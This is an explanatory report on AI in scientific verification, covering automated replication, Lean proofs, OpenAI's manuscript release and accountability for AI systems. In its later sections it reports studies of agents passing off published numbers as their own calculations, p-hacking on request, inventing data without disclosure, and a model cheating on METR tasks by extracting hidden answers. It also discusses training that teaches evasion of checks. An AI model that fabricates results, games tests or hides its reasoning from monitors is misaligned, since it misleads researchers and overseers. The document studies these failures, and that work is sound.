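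Shared errors could also spread across a whole field. In Scientific American, the psychologist Molly Crockett compares reliance on AI in science to monoculture in farming, which is efficient but leaves the whole crop vulnerable to a single pest. If every journal uses the same AI reviewer, a fault that it can't recognise will get past all of them. Sharing a reviewer also makes a sound paper more likely to be rejected by every journal its author tries. If three journals each wrongly reject 16% of sound papers and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given sound paper is 0.4%. If they share a tool that has the same error rate and always gives the same verdict, the chance is 16%.

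These problems are smallest where a checker can compare a claim with something outside the text. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) argues that automation gives checkers a lasting advantage on questions such as whether a cited paper exists, whether the numbers agree and whether the code does what the authors describe. The same technology helps the writer as much as the reviewer when judgements are based on how convincing a paper sounds.

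## Can automated replication and formal proof do the checking?

In the inspection game, when the cost of a check falls, the share of bad work falls in proportion. AI has made several checks cheaper, including rerunning an author's code, rebuilding an analysis from its written description, trying other reasonable analyses of the same data, and verifying a mathematical proof.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to test whether the main results of ten management studies held up under other reasonable analyses. At list prices, the models cost $553 for all ten papers, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. The eight-hour check by a person in the earlier example costs $400.

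### How an AI system reproduces a paper

The cheapest systems assess a paper without running any code or experiments. Agentic Reproducibility Assessment, which Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARA*, reads a paper and maps how its data, methods, experiments and results connect. It grades each part from 1 (missing) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild it). The final score is the square root of the product of the detail and connection scores, so a paper with 0.9 for detail and 0.4 for connections gets 0.6. On 213 articles from ReScience C, a journal for computational reproductions, the system matched human assessments with 61% accuracy, and its scores were on average about one grade too high. The human assessments came from attempts to reproduce the work, which can run into obstacles that don't show in the text. The system can therefore point out missing information, but a high score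 is weak evidence that the results are right.

Other systems redo the analysis. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes one. First, language models extract the methods from the paper, find the data files and copy the results tables with the numbers removed. An agent then writes new code from the extracted methods and fills in the tables. It can't see the paper, the original code or the results, because in early trials agents often copied the published numbers. A program compares the new tables with the originals cell by cell, and then another agent looks for the cause of each difference.

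Kohler and colleagues tried automated replication on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents produced coefficients with the same sign as the paper's in 85% to 91% of cases. The best agent came within the original margin of error for more than 80% of the coefficients. Most failures arose because a paper described its methods incompletely or differently from its code. Agents' mistakes caused fewer failures. A mismatch can therefore result from a poor description of the methods even when the published number is correct.

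### How often does it work?

Agents do best when they have working code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code for 54 papers. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers, and Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) did so in 36%. Codex often failed because software packages were missing or file paths existed only on the author's computer.

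The Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions of social science papers, compared teams that used AI with teams that didn't. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that left ChatGPT to work with minimal supervision reproduced 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer coding errors.

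The 37% figure is out of date as an estimate of what AI can do alone, because an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, appeared in 2025. A more lasting concern is that teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than teams with an AI assistant. People may look less closely at code when they expect a tool to check it for them.

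Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce, because an agent may have to train a model again. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents each tried to reproduce 100 such papers, with up to 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 papers, Qwen3.6-27B 13 and MiniMax-M2.7 10. DeepSeek's model reproduced 41% of the papers in the "Run" tier, 27% in "Retrain" and 12% in "Reimplement". It used only about a quarter of its computing time, so a shortage of time can't explain most of its failures. None of these three models is among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones would probably reproduce more papers.

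Stronger models can't supply what authors leave out. *PaperDoctor* (2026) turned the experimental claims of 40 papers into plans for reproducing them, and 47% of the plans never ran a command, usually because the authors' files didn't explain how to. For papers chosen for prominent presentation at ICML, 132 of 167 plans ran, but only 19 gave the reported number. For AI-written papers, 18 of 86 plans ran, and 13 of those matched. A mismatch may come from a fault in the paper, a mistake in the plan, or chance differences between training runs.

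### False alarms and false passes

People had already obtained the results that Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents for, so an agent that got one wrong would have raised a false alarm. Claude Code got at least one wrong in 22% of the papers. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 papers, of which 9% can't be reproduced even approximately, as in SCORE. If it flags all 90 of those and 22% of the other 910, it flags about 290 papers, of which about 200 are sound.

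A person then has to settle each flag. If the agent costs $56 per paper and the person costs $400 per flag, checking a paper costs $172 on average, which is less than half the cost of having a person check everything but three times the cost of the agent alone. In the inspection game, the share of papers with such faults would fall from 20% to about 9%, or to about 3% if nobody had to follow up false alarms.

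Agents can also pass work that they should fail. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files. When Claude Code also had the published paper, it recognised only 63%, and otherwise tended to report numbers from the paper as if it had calculated them. In another test, the agents had the paper and were told to choose the analysis closest to the published one. Claude Code then recognised 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex 60%. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but a journal would be wise to hide the published results from the agent and ask it what the code produces.

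Rewards can also push a checker to report faults that aren't there. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual AI systems found 30 to 71 of them, and together they found 93. The other seven were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false positives, so a tool that objected to every sentence could have scored well. If developers choose or train tools by such a score, they reward false alarms. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions an agent that raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of 111 computational-physics papers, but that share is an error rate only if the concerns are right.

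A penalty for false reports would help. If a checker earns r for a real fault and loses d for a false one, reporting a suspected fault pays when the probability that it is real exceeds:

d/(r + d)

If a checker is rewarded for finding real faults and not penalized for false reports, it should report every suspicion. If the penalty for a false report is three times the reward for a real fault, the checker should report only faults that are at least 75% likely to be real. To apply the penalty, somebody has to know which reports are false. One way to do this is to mix in papers that experts have already found to be sound.

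### What a rerun can't test

An AI agent that reruns a paper's code won't detect invented data, and neither will any other code check. A reanalysis can mislead in a different way, because a result that changes under another reasonable analysis may still be right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* makes this point about its own findings.

Neither check shows whether a new study would give the same result. If an experiment consists entirely of computation, an AI agent can generate new data itself and needs mainly computing time. But a psychologist still has to recruit participants, and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Suppose a replication takes 30 days of work, 12 of them for planning, analysis and writing. Even if AI did all of those parts, the researchers' work would fall by only 40%.

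Access to data also limits automated replication, because an agent has nothing to rerun if the author doesn't reply to a request for data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers asked authors for the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers from *Science* and could reproduce only 26% of them.

### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics suits automated checking best because a complete proof contains all the evidence for its claim. The author or an AI system translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) explains that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof only when every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

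A proof that Lean accepts is also just as good if it took a thousand attempts to find. A significant experimental result, however, is less convincing if it was the best of 20, so selecting results after the fact misleads readers of AI-generated experiments.

People must still judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose someone formalising Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, accidentally leaves in an assumption that the number is odd. No number is both even and odd, so the statement applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Readers should also check that the proof doesn't rest on an added axiom or on "sorry", a word that lets Lean users leave a gap to fill later. Lean can list any that the proof uses.

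Mistakes in formal statements are common. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed theorems from 50 papers in that leading journal. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another seven cases, the Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by October 2026. Authors can make formal statements easier to check by listing where they depart from the text, as *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) does.

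Checking a proof in Lean is much more reliable than asking language models whether it looks right. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol formalised arguments that had already been through several AI reviews. The work took eight days of continuous computing, and by the second day it had revealed gaps that the reviews had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof that passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude and Codex models. OSVerify, another AI checking tool, then found an error that affected three places, so the earlier checks may have shared a blind spot.

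A formal check can also confirm that an alleged error is real. *KAPPA* (2026) combines AI agents with Lean to examine proofs in statistics papers. In three papers with published corrections, it found every published error and raised no false alarms. In one, it produced a counterexample to a false statement, and readers can check that counterexample without trusting the agent that found it. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate. Still, a reward for certified counterexamples would avoid most of the problems with bounties.

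Formalisation is getting easier. By 2 October 2026, automated systems had produced accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in the Annals dataset.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

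The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

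The number of problems attempted affects how reliable the results without a formal proof are. Suppose the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. That would add 73 false solutions, so about one in six claimed solutions would be wrong. Lean would reject all 73 if the formal statements matched the original problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

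No independent assessment of the whole collection seems to have appeared by the end of November. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 families, but mainly to extract ideas that others could reuse, and left their validity for later study.

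The most informative check so far covers eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which also features in the October release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. The preprints all concern central problems, so they may not be typical of the collection, but they suggest that a manuscript can reach a true conclusion by an argument that is wrong as written.

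Even a formally verified result may be hard to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lean also doesn't check who had an idea first. When OpenAI released ten formally verified results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

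Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. If 58% of the manuscripts lack a formal proof and an expert needs two days to check each, checking them would take about 840 days of expert time. Requiring a formal proof before asking people to read a paper would shift much of that work to the paper's producer. Reviewers would still have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim and decide whether the result was new and worth knowing.

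### Which claims now have a cheap check?

| Claim | Is there a cheap, trustworthy check? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its assumptions | Yes, if someone has formalised the proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| The code gives the reported numbers | Mostly, if data and code are available | Whether a mismatch is the agent's mistake |
| Other reasonable analyses give a similar result | Cheap, but open to interpretation | Which analyses are reasonable |
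| A computational experiment gives the same result again | Not yet reliable | Whether the failure lies in the paper or the attempt |
| A new study with people or materials would agree | No | The whole result, after new research |
| The data are genuine | No | Whether original records support them |

Cheaper checks may also change which parts of their work researchers neglect or misreport. A researcher who expects an agent to rerun her code has good reason to correct it, but no new reason to report an experiment honestly if nobody will repeat it or inspect the original records. A journal that automates its code checks could spend the money it saves on inspecting those records, or on replicating a few papers chosen at random.

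## Can reputation and sanctions reach an AI system?

Even if faults become easy to find, the risk of being caught deters only someone with something to lose. A researcher who does a careless analysis risks her job and her reputation. If an AI system does the analysis, she may know little about how it was done, and the system may have nothing to lose.

### What reputation requires

Reputation can hold a researcher to standards under four conditions. She keeps the same identity from one piece of work to the next, others can trace a fault back to her, she would lose future rewards if they exposed it, and the prospect of that loss changes how she works.

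AI systems don't have a lasting identity in this sense. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, for different users and under different instructions, and a copy usually has no record of what the others did. Developers also replace models within months. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was among the newer models that Kirgis and colleagues still planned to test. By 15 November, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was building with Fable 5.2. If a developer had a one-in-six chance of replacing a given version each month, only 11% of versions would still be in use after a year. Gino's first sanctions, by comparison, came 11 years after her 2012 paper.

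The rewards for a paper go to the person who publishes it. A developer might withdraw a model with a bad record, but there seems to be no evidence that this prospect makes any model do more careful research. A model's parameters also normally stay fixed while people use it, so punishing it for one paper can't change how it writes the next. To change that, its developer has to retrain it or a user has to give it different instructions.

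Faults may be easier to trace in AI systems than in people. A complete workflow record shows which model version did what. Anyone with access to the system can also reset it and run it again on different data to see whether it chooses the same analysis. A researcher may say that she would have chosen the same analysis whatever the results, but nobody can test her claim this way.

### Error, compliance and exploiting the score

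An AI system cuts corners if it presents work as more reliable than it is, whether or not it does so intentionally. The cause still matters, because a mistake, a bad request and a badly designed test need different remedies.

*Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example of plain error. GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values in a dataset but still ran an ordinary linear regression, which those values distorted. It reported a relationship that a more suitable test did not support, though nobody had asked for that result.

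In other cases the user asks the AI system for flawed work. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex reanalysed four published papers that had found no effect. According to a software page on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, which meant trying other approaches and reporting the most significant result.

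In one such search on the same page, the best of 1,000 defensible analyses of a dataset with no effect had a p-value of 0.001. A single planned test would give a result that strong by chance only once in 1,000 times. When the software's developer repeated the whole search on 200 datasets with no effect, a result at least that significant turned up in 64% of them.

Users also ask AI systems for help finding significant results in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff test product changes on randomly chosen customers. One user asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. In some sessions, the agent recommended ways to get one, such as removing data from unfavourable days.

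Even a vague request can lead an AI agent to report a false positive. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result in about 5%.

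The data covered nine outcomes at two dates. An agent that tested all 18 once and reported the best result would find something significant about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The two higher rates suggest that those agents also searched across subgroups or statistical models. The rates show that the reported p-values mean little. They don't show that the agents lied, because the instructions encouraged exploration and asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

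A system can also exploit the way others score its work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The 71-hour estimate,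 for example, has a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### When a task has no honest answer

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks they could not complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. In one task, a file of sensor readings contained column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, invented statistics for them and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

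Across 33 scenarios and 231 runs, 34.2% of the outputs were unreliable. Annotators judged 36 runs (15.6%) to be misconduct and another 43 to be poor work without misconduct. Claude committed misconduct in one of its 33 runs, and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary research goes wrong, because every scenario was a trap. Yang and colleagues used only three scenarios for each kind of fault, and they labelled the outputs themselves without measuring how well the annotators agreed. None of the models misused test data or picked out favourable metrics, although Luo and colleagues had found that complete AI research systems chose results partly by their test scores. The way developers build such a system may introduce faults that the underlying model doesn't show by itself.

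The most useful result concerns the instructions. The standard ones forbade the model to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data scenarios with and without this pressure, 63 times each:

| Instructions | Report completed with invented data | Invention not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| With pressure to finish | 57% | 21% |
| Without pressure | 56% | 3% |

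Yang and colleagues also write that every model invented data in all three of these scenarios, a claim that doesn't fit their own repeat runs. But the contrast in disclosure is large, so whoever writes the instructions can strongly influence whether readers learn that the data are invented.

### Holding human authors responsible

The usual answer is to hold people responsible for what their AI systems produce. Since 2023, leading journals including Nature and Science have refused to list AI systems as authors, because an author must be able to answer for the work. Lovén explains that authorship keeps credit and responsibility together, and that standard lists of contributor roles also assume every contributor is a person who can bear responsibility. For example, *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents, names the AI tools that helped write its software, and its author "takes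 full responsibility for the resulting code".

Unlike the AI system, the human author in this arrangement keeps the same name from one paper to the next, wants future jobs and funding, and can respond to the risk of exposure by checking more carefully.

arXiv's one-year ban works this way. Thomas Dietterich announced in May 2026 that it would apply when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output. His reasoning, as 404 Media reports, is that nobody can then trust anything in the paper. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, arXiv requires peer-reviewed work in only some cases, and it typically lifts all restrictions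 after three such papers.

arXiv's high standard of proof protects authors from unreliable AI-text detectors, and banned authors can appeal. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a paper from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration but may suspend the member who submitted the paper.

The main doubt is whether arXiv can enforce penalties. Times Higher Education cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint sites in 2025. Reese Richardson, who led the study of paper mills described earlier, points out that arXiv staff would have to judge thousands of manuscripts a year and respond to appeals. He argues that if they punish only a few authors, the rest have little reason to change.

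The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how often arXiv would need to impose bans. Suppose that looking up every reference takes an author two hours, that one in ten unchecked papers contains an invented reference, and that a ban sets her back 160 hours of work. Checking saves her time on average only if arXiv issues bans for more than one in eight papers with invented references (2/(0.1 × 160) = 12.5%). If it issues bans for one in 20, skipping the check saves her two hours and sets her back an average of 0.8 hours.

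Liability also works only for faults that a careful author could have found. Suppose an author's agent tries hundreds of analyses and returns only one. Reading the final code closely is no more likely to reveal the other analyses than skimming it, so a penalty gives authors no reason to read more closely. It may still persuade them to demand the workflow record or do the analysis themselves.

### Why free new identities weaken sanctions

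Journals could try to give AI systems reputations of their own, but a system might shed a bad reputation by changing its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed a similar problem among internet users, who could register again under new names.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains. After each round some players leave and newcomers replace them. When everyone has to keep one name, cooperation can last, because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, and players who trust newcomers will trust the cheat too.

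Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers have to cooperate anyway. Starting again under a new name then costs a cheat as much as the cheating gained. Unfortunately, honest newcomers pay as well. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about:

1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 5% with 10% turnover and 11% with 20% turnover. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

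Developers replace AI models often. If journals gave every new version a clean record, a developer could shed a bad reputation by releasing the same model under a new name. If journals distrusted every new version, sound work by a better model would have to go through extra checks. arXiv already applies a similar check to human authors by requiring new ones to find an endorser.

Friedman and Resnick consider a bond that participants forfeit if an authority finds misconduct. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community, without revealing who holds it. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that online accountability usually fails more because people can discard their identities than because they are anonymous. These schemes rely on people being hard to copy. Since AI models are easy to copy, a journal would have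 to tie each system's identifier to a person or company that can't easily start again under a new identity.

### Track records for model versions

Even if a bad record doesn't deter an AI system, it can give people reason not to rely on that system. A fault in one copy is evidence about every copy, because they share the same parameters and will tend to behave alike under the same instructions. One researcher's fabrication is much weaker evidence about her colleagues. In the repeat runs of SciIntegrity-Bench, nearly every model made the same decision about whether to invent data each time it faced the same scenario.

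Testers can therefore run a version hundreds of times to learn how it behaves before many people use it, which nobody could do with a human researcher. If the version fabricated data in 1% of runs on a certain kind of task, there would be more than a 95% chance of at least one fabrication in 300 independent test runs.

However, a good record on one task may not carry over to another. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it selected its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. Gunsilius and colleagues also warn that findings about a particular model soon go out of date.

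One proposed alternative is to test the individual analysis. After an agent finishes, the method resets it and runs it again on many smaller samples of the same data. It then compares how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable and when it doesn't. In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna picked the same analysis in 10.1% of samples where the result looked favourable and 0.3% of the others. Correcting for this difference reduced false positives from 98% to 5%.

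The correction took 640 reruns for each analysis and can hide real effects. In a version with a real effect, a planned test would detect the effect 79% of the time, but the corrected test, using 240 reruns, detected it only 49.5% of the time. The correction also can't account for a person who keeps rewording the request until she likes the answer.

An AI model can build a track record only if papers identify which model did the work. Lovén proposes that every AI-assisted paper come with a machine-readable record of the model version, data, prompts and human decisions. He adds that the obvious organisations to keep these records, such as arXiv, lack the resources to store and verify them.

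### Making developers answerable

Unlike a model, a developer has a lasting name and future income, and it can change the model. But its commercial reputation depends on what customers want, and some customers want positive results, as the product testers did.

Lovén cites credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the firms they rate, as a warning. Concern for their reputation kept corporate ratings informative for three decades. It failed to do so when financial products became complex enough for issuers to shop around for a good rating, fees during the boom outweighed caution, and regulation guaranteed demand for ratings, even inaccurate ones. Researchers could likewise shop around for the AI system that gives them the most publishable results.

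For reputation to work, customers also have to hear about faults. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as robust oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

Legal liability could make faults expensive for developers even when customers don't mind them. Assigning liability is difficult because users write many of the instructions, and in SciIntegrity-Bench the instructions accounted for most of the difference in disclosure. One could hold developers responsible for faults that occur under ordinary instructions, and users for faults they asked for. A court or journal would need the workflow record to tell these cases apart.

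### Retraining and the risk of teaching to the check

Unlike a sanction, retraining changes an AI system directly, and the improvement reaches every copy of the new version. Retraining is safest on tasks where someone knows the right answer. *Fisher-R1*, for example, provides 425 statistical tasks with expert-verified answers, so an agent can't succeed on them just by sounding careful.

Rewarding a model in training for passing a check that misses some faults can teach it to produce those faults. Suppose a model writes 1,000 papers, of which 700 are sound, 200 have faults that an automated checker detects and 100 have faults that it misses. The developer then retrains the model until every paper passes. If the model has learned to avoid the detectable faults, 900 papers are now sound. If it has learned to replace them with faults that the checker misses, only 700 are sound and 300 have hidden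 faults. The checker passes all 1,000 papers in both cases. Liu and colleagues describe the same process across a whole field, where production adapts to the weaknesses of its evaluators.

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to evade detection. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

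Developers can look for this problem by keeping some checks out of training, such as an expert inspection of the original records behind a random sample of papers. If the pass rate rises on the training check but not on the reserved one, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checker. Once developers train on the reserved check too, they need a new one. arXiv has a similar difficulty with its screening tools. Sigurðsson says they don't stay useful for long because AI systems change and authors react to each new measure.
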